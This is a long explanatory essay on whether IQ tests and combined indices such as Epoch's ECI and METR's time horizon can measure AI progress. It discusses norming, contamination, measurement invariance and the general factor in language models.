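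Sources also disagree about GPT-5.4 Pro's score in April 2026. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) lists the vision version at 145, tied with xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives 150 without specifying the version. The reports may cover different versions, or the same version on different days, since the scores are rolling averages.

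The five points don't matter much, because scores on the public test can't go much higher. If each question is worth 3 points all the way up, as it is near the bottom, a perfect score is about 85 + (3 × 22) = 151. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had already scored 147, according to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*. The best models probably make at most one or two mistakes per attempt.

The unpublished test still separated the leading models in July 2026. The Taiwanese news site ETtoday, in *AI智商天花板再刷新* (2026), reported scores of 136 for two versions of GPT-5.6, 130 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and between about 117 and 123 for Claude Opus 4.8 and a third version of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was the first model to score above 130 on this test. Because the test has no published answers to memorise, this result is better evidence of skill at puzzles than the higher scores on the public test, although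 a model can still get used to the format by training on similar puzzles from elsewhere.

### The same puzzle in pictures and in words

In April 2025, o1 Pro scored 122 on a text version of the Mensa Norway puzzles, but its vision version scored 86 on the images, according to CryptoSlate. The gap was smaller on the unpublished test, where the scores were 107 and 97. That June, the top ten models in Voronoi's ranking were all text-only.

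A very easy puzzle from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues shows how much a description can help. The top row has a green square followed by a red triangle. The bottom row has a green square followed by a question mark, and the answer is a red triangle.

A model that gets the puzzle as an image has to find the four cells and tell them apart from the answer options underneath. It also has to recognise the shapes and colours, and see that the two green squares are the same figure, before it can look for a rule. A model that gets the puzzle in words reads something like "green square, red triangle; green square, blank". Whoever wrote the description has already identified the figures and used the same two words for both squares. The model only has to continue a repeated phrase, which is very close to what language models do in training.

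Harder puzzles give away more. Suppose each cell of a three-by-three grid contains some crossing lines and a dot in one corner:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 line, dot top left | 2 lines, dot top right | 3 lines, dot bottom right |
| Middle row | 1 line, dot top right | 2 lines, dot bottom right | 3 lines, dot bottom left |
| Bottom row | 1 line, dot bottom right | 2 lines, dot bottom left | ? |

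In this form the puzzle is fairly easy. Each row goes from one line to three, and the dot moves one corner clockwise at each step, so the missing cell has three lines and a dot in the top left.

Someone looking at the drawing would have to count the crossing lines, and every model in the study by Abdelkarim and colleagues scored zero at counting overlapping shapes. The viewer would also have to realise that the number of lines matters and their angle doesn't. The table leaves out the angle because its writer knew the answer. A careful description of the kind Lott aimed for would include the angles, so the model would have to work out that they are irrelevant. But even a careful writer has to turn the lines into a number and the position of the dot into a name.

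Putting a puzzle into words can also make it harder. People see at a glance that a figure is symmetrical or that one shape is another turned on its side, but describing this may take a whole paragraph. Most people would probably do worse on Lott's version than on the original.

The worded test is therefore a different test from the Mensa test, not just an easier version, yet its IQ scores are based on the norms of people who looked at pictures. It separates a model's reasoning from its ability to interpret images, as Lott intended. But an IQ of 122 on the worded puzzles does not mean that the model would beat 93 percent of people at the picture test.

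In 2024, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspected that fixing the models' vision might take a separate, specialised architecture rather than small improvements. OpenAI's leading models have since caught up on matrix puzzles, by whatever method. ETtoday reports that the vision version of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished test, the same as the text version. Matrix puzzles are only one of the four kinds of visual task in the WAIS-IV study, so this score doesn't show how the newest models would do on the other three.

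### An IQ score without an IQ test

In May 2026 the website AI IQ began publishing IQ scores for more than 50 models. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* explains that the site's creator, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, estimates the scores from results on 12 AI benchmarks. Digital Today points out that the scores don't come from a human IQ test.

Shea sorts the benchmarks into four areas. Abstract reasoning, for example, relies on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of pattern puzzles, and mathematics includes FrontierMath. The other two areas are programming and academic knowledge. He converts each benchmark result into an IQ, combines the results within each area, and takes the plain average of the four:

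IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) / 4

The conversion uses what the site calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". Benchmarks that are easy, or whose questions have probably leaked into training data, get a lower ceiling to limit how much they can raise a model's IQ. A model needs results in at least two areas, and missing results lower its score. In mid-May, GPT-5.5 ranked first at about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 132 and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 131.

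A deviation IQ requires a norm sample, but Shea's curves aren't based on one. A representative group of adults would get almost nothing right on FrontierMath.

Norming a very hard mathematics benchmark like an IQ test can produce a useless IQ. Suppose that 1,000 adults take the benchmark, and that 990 score zero while 10 score 20 percent. The average is 0.2 percent and the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points. A model that scores 50 percent is about 25 standard deviations above the average, so its IQ would be 100 + (15 × 25) = 475.

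Shea's curves avoid absurd results like this only because he chose which IQ to assign to each benchmark score. If he had drawn them a little higher or lower, GPT-5.5 could have had an IQ of 120 or 150, and no data on people could show which was right.

One critic quoted by VentureBeat pointed out that GPT-5.5 has reached saturation on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but fails half the time on ClockBench, which tests whether models can read clocks. A single score doesn't show this unevenness. Another critic it quoted complained that Shea hasn't explained how he made or checked the curves. Shea lists the benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but he hasn't published the raw data or the exact formulas.

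The site also has an "EQ" score for emotional intelligence, which involves even more judgment. Anthropic's Claude grades one of the score's two components, so Shea subtracts 200 rating points from Anthropic's models on that component to offset possible favouritism.

The ranking still has some value because the order of the models comes largely from real benchmark results. Some users have also said, in VentureBeat and elsewhere, that one chart is easier to follow than a dozen tables. Its weakness is the human scale. AI IQ puts GPT-4 Turbo near 75, below about 95 percent of people, but on the WAIS-IV, a human intelligence test, the same model scored 136 for verbal comprehension and 50 for perceptual reasoning.

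## Whether the scores can be placed on one scale

Siri's 23.94 is a mark out of 100 and ChatGPT's 155 indicates a rank among people, so one can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. Doing so would give a gain of 131 points over the seven years between the tests, or almost 19 a year.

### Scoring ChatGPT on Siri's scale

The Liu-Shi scale stops at 100, so no system can score 155 on it. Liu and Shi's weights give 3 points each for hearing a question and answering in sound, and 4 each for reading a picture and drawing one. The version of ChatGPT that Roivainen tested handled only text, so it would lose all 14 of those points. By this rough calculation, it would score 86 with perfect answers to everything else, slightly above the twelve-year-olds' 84.5 and well below the eighteen-year-olds' 97.

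The same chatbot scores higher than nearly all adults on Roivainen's test but lower than a teenager on the test given to Siri. On Siri's scale, the rise is at most 62 points, assuming full marks for storytelling and guessing and the same weights in 2016 as in 2014.

The two tests also reward different behaviour. In one of Liu and Shi's sample questions, the system has to draw a rectangle of any size, while detailed definitions earn extra points under Roivainen's manual.

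Liu and Shi intended to measure how fast AI was improving, and their project provides the only early rate of improvement on a single scale. Google's score rose from 26.5 in 2014 to 47.28 in 2016, or about 10 points a year. *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* calls this kind of improvement great, but notes that the machines still scored below six-year-olds. At 10 points a year, Google would have reached the eighteen-year-olds' score of 97 around 2021 and the top of the scale soon afterwards. But even this rate is doubtful, because the researchers may have changed the scoring between the two tests.

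### Why IQ points don't add up

Even if everyone had used one proper IQ test from the start, IQ points would be a poor unit of progress, because an IQ reflects how many people score lower, not how much ability separates them. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking about a third of all people, while going from 145 to 160 means overtaking about one person in 770. Both are gains of 15 points, but the formula doesn't measure which takes more improvement.

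High scores have the further problem that hardly anyone has them. If scores follow the bell curve, a norm sample of 2,450 people, the size of the one for the WAIS-III, should contain the following numbers:

| IQ | Share of people above it | Expected number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.9% | 389 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 56 |
| 145 | 0.13% | 3.3 |
| 155 | 0.012% | 0.3 |
| 170 | 0.00015% | 0.004 |

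The makers of the test would need three or four samples of that size to expect a single person above 155.

The IQ scale also has an upper limit. With about eight billion people alive, the best of them at any test would have an IQ of about 195. A machine that beats everyone has no rank among people, so an IQ score for it would be meaningless.

Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* tries to avoid the problem of small norm samples by using mathematics contests. It counts how many Americans out of a birth year of 4.1 million reach each level and converts that share to an IQ using the bell curve. About 7,000 a year qualify for the AIME, a selective high-school contest, so qualifying corresponds to a "Math IQ" of 144. Six make the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which corresponds to 170, and an American gets a perfect Olympiad score about once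 every two years, which corresponds to 177.

This does use real people, but six Americans make the team because the team has six places, and most teenagers never enter these contests. The results also make a strange record of progress. By Canary Institute's account, AI systems first reached both 144 and 170 in 2024, then 171 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. After 2024, AI went from just missing a gold medal to a perfect score, which most mathematicians would probably consider a large improvement, but the numbers make it look as if progress nearly stopped.

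### Altman's standard deviation a year

Sam Altman's remark that AI seems to gain one standard deviation of IQ every year turns IQ points into a speed. He may have made it at an event in Tokyo on 3 February 2025, where he talked on stage with SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, although the summary of their talk by SoftBank (2025) has him discussing AI agents for companies and doesn't mention IQ. Despite his caveat that it was not scientifically accurate, the remark is specific enough to compare with Tracking AI's scores:

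| Test | First score | Later score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-4, March 2024: 85 | o3, April 2025: 136 | 47 |
| Public | o3, April 2025: 136 | GPT-5.4 Pro, April 2026: 145 or 150 | 9 to 14 |
| Unpublished | o3, April 2025: 116 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026: 136 | 16 |

The last row closely matches Altman's 15 points and comes from the better of the two tests. The rate in the first row is three times his figure. The rate in the second is a little below it, at least partly because a perfect result on the public test gives a score of only about 151.

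The best verbal score on the Wechsler tests fell from 155 in 2023 to 145 in 2024 because the researchers used a different edition and different models. If chatbots had gained 15 points a year from ChatGPT's 155, they would have passed 195 in late 2025, which is beyond the human scale.

Altman's yearly gain of one standard deviation is also smaller than it sounds. Each question on the public test is worth about 3 points, so the gain amounts to five more correct puzzles out of 35.

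### A projection for 2026

Jaš and Gams made a more exact forecast in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* in October 2025. They drew a straight line through the top monthly scores on each of the two Tracking AI tests from May 2024 to September 2025, then extended both lines by a year. The best scores had risen from about 80 to about 140 on the public test and from about 70 to about 125 on the unpublished test.

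Jaš and Gams's projection for the public test reaches 160 in May 2026 and 170 in September, but the test's maximum score is about 151. They report that results on it ranged from 85 to 145, so the projection was leaving the test's range almost as soon as it began. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 145 or 150 in April 2026 was close to the maximum but still below the projection.

The forecast for the unpublished test seems much better because it ended close to the actual score, but it rises about twice as fast as the scores did. Its line reaches 140 in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 scored 136 in July. The line was also supposed to describe the past, but it puts the best score in April 2025 at 100, when o3 was already at 116. It rises by about 34 points a year, while the actual scores between those two dates rose by about 16 points a year. It ended only a few points too high because it started 16 points too low.

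The pair also ran a jump diffusion model, a tool from finance that adds sudden jumps to a random drift. It projected scores of about 170 on the public test and 154 on the unpublished one by late 2026. They scaled the model's movements by an "extremity" factor, which they set to 0.5. They called the result conservative, although its projection for the unpublished test was higher than the straight-line one.

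Jaš and Gams's paper deserves little weight, since one of its references has an identifier ending in "12345" that looks like a placeholder. But they sensibly suspect contamination on the public test and warn that talk of AI surpassing human IQ may rest on a false sense that AI and human scores are comparable.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

AI benchmarks have a similar problem. When a benchmark is hard for one generation of models, the next generation scores near the maximum, so there may be no benchmark that is useful for testing both an old model and a new one. To compare such models, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

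The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D. A logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, turns the gap into a score between 0 and 1:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the model gets 50 percent. The slope a says how quickly the score changes around that point. Rearranging the formula gives the gap for any known score p:

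C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known results.

A made-up example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, shows how this works:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

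The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0. The old model got 50 percent on that benchmark, so its capability is also 0. The middle model got 88 percent on it, and ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, so its capability is 2. It got 12 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 4. The new model got 73 percent on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5.

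The method places the old and new models 5 units apart, even though they never took the same test. It predicts that the new model would score about 99 percent on the easy benchmark and the old one about 2 percent on the hard one. The comparison depends entirely on the middle model, which took both tests. Without its scores, there would be no way to tell how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one, or how far apart the old and new models are.

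The last step is to choose convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In the example, setting the old model at 130 and the new one at 150 makes each unit worth 4 points and puts the middle model at 138.

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad ability behind many tasks. But an ECI of 150 does not correspond to an IQ of 150, since the ECI has no human norm sample and no maximum. Its unit is more even, though. A gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, because it always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor.

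The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it combines. Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and some results come from developers' own reports, which may leave out bad scores. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself to limit this, and requires at least four results per model. Because the index is calculated from all the models' results together, a model's number can shift slightly when results for other models are added.

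### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

These are the ECI values of some leading models, with 90 percent intervals where they are at hand:

| Release | Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
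| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | |

The last value comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, that model's successor scores 5.2 points higher on a benchmark of professional work. Those points are on that benchmark's scale, so they can't be added to 167, for the same reason that Siri's score can't be subtracted from ChatGPT's.

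The index rose by about 7 points a year from GPT-4 to o1-mini, and by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90 percent faster. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen almost linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, while models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

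The size of the speed-up depends partly on where the slow period begins. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release, and Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for a third as long. Any comparison of recent years with that year will show a large speed-up. The rate of 14 points a year since 2024 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on GPT-4.

### METR's time horizon

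A 14-point gain on the ECI doesn't show what else a model can now do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models in a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a person. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and calculates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

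METR fits a logistic curve here too, this time to the logarithm of the human working time. In a simple version, with horizon h and task length t:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and k is 1. On a 15-minute task its odds of success are 60 / 15, or 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80 percent of the time. On a four-hour task the odds are 1 to 4, so it succeeds 20 percent of the time. Task lengths are measured by how long people take, and the model may finish a 60-minute task in a few minutes.

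METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes and GPT-5 214 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026, so the horizon doubled every four and a half months or faster.

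The exact rate depends on which years go into the calculation, even within METR's own January table:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical assumptions, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80 percent horizon. That is about sevenfold growth in a year, much closer to the middle row than to the last row.

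METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. If a model completes nearly all of them, its 50 percent point lies beyond the longest tasks and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. One or two extra failures on the few very long tasks could then move the estimate by many hours, just as an IQ score of 155 can depend on a few answers to the hardest questions.

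The ECI and the time horizon show a fairly similar pace of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. This only partly confirms the pace, because the 5-point rule itself came from comparing the two measures. Still, if the models had only been getting better at multiple-choice questions, their horizons on long software tasks would probably not have kept up.

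The same progress appears as a straight line in ECI points and an exponential curve in hours, so anyone who says that AI is improving exponentially needs to specify the unit. Progress since 2023 has been fast in both units.

### Voice assistants and chatbots on one curve

Neither measure includes Siri. The ECI could include the Siri of 2016 only if it had results on benchmarks that other models have also taken, and it would score zero on most of them. The formula cannot place a system that always scores zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Such a system could be slightly too weak for the tests or far too weak. METR's curve has the same problem with systems that always score zero, and its record goes back only to 2019.

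A chatbot could take Siri's test instead. Liu and Shi describe a bank of 600 questions for it. A current chatbot that hears, speaks, sees and draws would probably score close to 100. That would show that it does better than Siri on this test, but not by how much, because anything above the level of a bright eighteen-year-old gets about the same mark.

A more basic problem is that a single scale assumes models rank in the same order on every benchmark. In the ECI formula, a more capable model has a higher expected score on all of them. Better chatbots do tend to be better at most things, but Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 whose mathematics results fit an ECI of 160.

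Voice assistants and chatbots can't be placed on one scale, because which scores higher depends on the test. In 2018 Siri correctly answered 79 percent of Loup Ventures' questions, which included commands such as setting a reminder. ChatGPT in March 2023 had no access to a phone's reminders or a kitchen's lights, so it would have scored lower than Siri on the commands, though much higher on the vocabulary questions.

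Two technologies can share a curve when they do the same job and that job has a unit of measurement. Horses, trains and aircraft have even less in common than Siri and ChatGPT, but they can go on one chart of travel speed because kilometres per hour mean the same thing for all of them.

One task that assistants and chatbots share is handling spoken requests from phone users. Loup Ventures tested assistants on this task from 2017 to 2019, and testers could put the same questions to the rebuilt Siri of 2026 and compare its score with the old ones. But Google Assistant had already reached 92.9 percent in 2019, so the test would have little room left to show progress. It also would not measure mathematics, software or most of the other abilities that make people call chatbots intelligent.

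For those abilities, measurements of progress begin with language models. The ECI values above cover the three and a half years from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a projection based on them cannot also include the seven years between Siri's score and ChatGPT's.

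## What an intelligence test measures when a machine takes it

A test score is only worth projecting into the future if it shows something beyond the test itself, as it does for people. At the start of the twentieth century, the Paris schools asked Alfred Binet for a way to identify pupils who would need extra help. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, explains that Binet had no direct way to measure intelligence, so he tested skills that he expected to correlate with it, such as language, memory and following directions. Whether testing such skills can also measure intelligence in machines depends on why it does so in people.

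### Why a short test works for people

A person's score on one mental test gives a rough hint of their scores on others. Psychologists express how closely two sets of scores go together as a correlation, which is 1 if they rise in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. People's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. With a correlation of 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on one test will typically be about one standard deviation above average on another.

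Combining tests gives a much better one. In the simplest version of Spearman's theory, each score has a part that all the tests share, g, and a part specific to that test. If the tests correlate at 0.5, g accounts for half of the variance in each (variance is the square of the standard deviation). In an average of ten tests, the specific parts mostly cancel out, and their variance falls to a tenth of what it was. The share of the variance that comes from g is then:

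0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 0.91

So g accounts for about 91 percent of the variance in the average, but only half of it on any one test.

Roitblat notes that IQ scores also predict a child's school grades in the following years, though fairly weakly.

All of these are facts about groups of people. Suppose that five people take a vocabulary subtest and a set of matrix puzzles, both scored from 1 to 19:

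| | Vocabulary | Matrix puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 10 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 |
| Carla | 10 | 12 |
| David | 12 | 8 |
| Emma | 14 | 13 |

The correlation is 0.43, close to the usual figure. Both averages are 10, and on the best-fitting line, the puzzle score rises 0.35 points for each extra point on vocabulary. A sixth person who scores 19 on vocabulary, 9 points above average, should get about 13 on the puzzles (10 + 0.35 × 9 = 13.15).

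If the sixth test-taker is instead a program that looks words up in a dictionary, it also gets 19 for vocabulary, but it gets 1 for puzzles because it can't do them. The prediction fails because the 0.35 describes how the two skills are related in the five people it came from. If a second program solves matrix puzzles but knows no words, the correlation between vocabulary and puzzle scores across the two programs is −1, so their scores have no general factor.

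For a similar reason, the link to school grades doesn't hold for the program. Children with large vocabularies have mostly picked up the words by listening and reading, which also helps them in class, but the program got its words from a file.

### Construct validity and measurement invariance

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two checks. Scores on tests of the same trait should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different traits. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with a geography quiz, there is little reason to think either measures mathematical ability in particular.

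*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the paper with the heart rate monitor on the robot arm, uses a definition with two other conditions. The trait has to exist, and differences in the trait have to cause the differences in scores. Showing that a trait exists can take a long time. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory separate from their short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to show this.

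Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the trait in the same way in both. The psychometrician William Meredith defined it in 1993 roughly like this:

F(X | T = t, group) = F(X | T = t)

Here X is the test score, T is the trait and F is the distribution of scores. The formula means that test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

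An English vocabulary test fails this condition if some of the children grew up speaking Spanish. A Spanish-speaking child will score lower than an equally intelligent English-speaking one. Digit Span also fails it, but in a chatbot's favour, because the chatbot can still read the digits while it answers.

### The objection to human tests

Sühr and colleagues' argument has three premises:

1. The makers of a human test choose its questions and scoring based on how a particular group of people answers.
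2. A score on the test means the same thing in another group only if the test is measurement invariant between the two groups.
3. Nobody has shown that human tests are measurement invariant between people and language models.

Therefore a model's score on a human test is not good evidence that the model has the human trait.

The first premise describes how psychologists make tests. The second is also hard to deny, although it sets a high standard. When a test fails to meet that standard, either the test or the trait itself works differently in the new group. Sühr and colleagues point out that the scores are not comparable in either case.

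They support the third premise with a personality experiment. They gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One statement, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading, which measures how strongly the answer depends on that trait, was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variance in the answers that the trait explains, which was 36 percent in people and about 6 percent in GPT-4.

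This is weak evidence about intelligence tests because it concerns personality and a single model from 2023. Giving one model a questionnaire 100 times is also more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people, and one person's answers would probably vary differently from a crowd's. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating a model as a population is disputable. Still, the third premise only requires that nobody has shown invariance, so anyone who reads a chatbot's IQ as a human IQ has to supply evidence of it.

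Similar average scores don't show that a test measures the same thing in a program as in people. Personality questionnaires often contain reversed statements, for which agreement counts against the trait. A program that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the normal statements and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3, in the middle of the scale, near most human averages. It would get the same score even if it couldn't read the questions.

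Even if this argument is right, a model that solves 30 of 35 new puzzles can solve puzzles of that kind. Sühr and colleagues also accept benchmarks as a way to rank models, but they object to inferring a human trait such as intelligence from a score.

### Programs that passed without general ability

One program shows how badly that step can go wrong. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes how it took standard tests made for people. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez Orallo, 2012), the program did quite well with only about 960 lines of code. That is about twice as much code as Ohlsson and colleagues needed just to connect ConceptNet to a preschool test.

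IQ tests reuse a few types of question, and some of these can be solved with a simple procedure. In the series 3, 7, 13, 21, the gaps between the numbers are 4, 6 and 8, so the next gap is 10 and the next number is 31. A few lines of code can calculate the gaps and continue the series, but they can't do anything else. A person who finds the answer has probably noticed the pattern without already knowing a procedure, which is why we can learn something about people from their answers.

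Roitblat describes the general mistake as inferring a system's method from its success. One of his examples is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are cut off.

A computer could try every arrangement and find that the dominoes can't cover the board. A person might reach the same answer by noticing that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both get full marks, but only the second method gives an immediate answer for a much larger board.

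The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who defends IQ tests as a measure of people, has pointed out that in the 1970s a few lines of code could beat anyone at recalling digits. He adds in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that old-fashioned AI programs could also beat people at vocabulary tests, analogies and matrix puzzles.

Pinker compares g to an overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, so an overall rating is useful to buyers. But it doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody can design a supercar by extending the rating upward. He thinks asking for the IQ of GPT-3 or AlphaGo makes no sense.

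Aaronson replies that by superintelligence he means understanding and insight, not memory or calculation speed. He also imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who sees no reason to expect one device to play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. The objection sounds reasonable, but computers do all three.

Pinker's examples are strong evidence against trusting a single subtest, but weaker evidence about chatbots. A 1970s program that recalled digits could do nothing else, while one chatbot can take the vocabulary test, the arithmetic test and the worded puzzles. To judge chatbots, we need to know whether those that do better on one of these tests also do better on the others.

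### Contamination

That comparison is only useful if the models' training data didn't include the answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and can solve a share p of the rest. Then its score is:

score = c + (1 − c) × p

If a model has memorised 40 percent of the answers and can solve half of the remaining questions, it scores 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 70 percent. On a new test of the same difficulty it would score 50 percent. On a test with 35 puzzles worth 3 IQ points each, the difference is 7 puzzles, or 21 points. The gap between o3's scores on the public and unpublished Tracking AI tests is about as large, although differences in difficulty could also explain some of it.

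Training data can raise a chatbot's test score by giving it practice as well as answers to memorise. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, by 115 points. A chatbot's training data probably includes far more practice material than anyone could read in 20 hours. The chatbot keeps this advantage on new questions if they follow a familiar format.

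In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a unique set of IQ tests for a computer. At the easier level, the computer's builders could supply data and algorithms specifically for the tests, as IBM had done for the quiz. At the harder level, the computer would have to organise the information by itself, and Detterman would count only a pass at this level as true intelligence.

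Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo answered that Sanghi and Dowe's program had already done so in 2003. But that program took standard tests, and the point of Detterman's proposal was to use questions nobody could prepare for.

Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may partly meet the harder condition, because developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks. That seems too generous, since developers collect enormous amounts of training text from the web, and public test questions can get in by accident.

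### Altered problems

Researchers can also change a familiar question in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands it, such as rewording it, reordering the answer options or changing the names in an arithmetic problem. Kearns cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which small changes like these drastically shifted models' scores. Sühr and colleagues cite research showing that language models do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. The answer to a sum is correct no matter how often it appears on the web, so this suggests that the models relied partly on familiarity.

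A well-known dispute concerns letter puzzles such as this one: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of their analogy problems, including puzzles like this. In 2024 Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the letter puzzles to use reordered alphabets, which they included with the questions. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse.

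Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when allowed to write and run code. If so, the altered puzzles tested counting as well as analogy. Altering a question can add a new difficulty, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model memorised the original.

These models are now several generations old, and GPT-5.6's score on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles is better evidence about current chatbots.

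Researchers can test models in ways they could not test people. They can give every model the same training on a task before the test, so that none has an advantage from extra practice. They can also erase a conversation and ask the question again with one word changed, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

New versions of a test often change the scores more than the ranking. Sühr and colleagues describe a study that recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models' accuracy changed considerably, but their order stayed the same. Later studies found exceptions, and rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Comparisons between people and models are even less reliable, since people don't train on the same data as models.

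### The general factor in language models

The best argument for testing machines this way is that their scores correlate too. In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac collected the results of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed models too similar to others or no longer on the site, which left 591.

They then compared the models on 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation:

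| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Variance explained by the general factor | 40 to 50% | 65.6% |

The general factor looks stronger in language models than in people, but part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 or more questions, so luck had little effect on the scores, which raised the correlations. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation falls to 0.63. The tests also used only text, and similar tests correlate more closely. People's scores on the verbal Wechsler subtests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, close to the models' 0.63 on the shorter tests.

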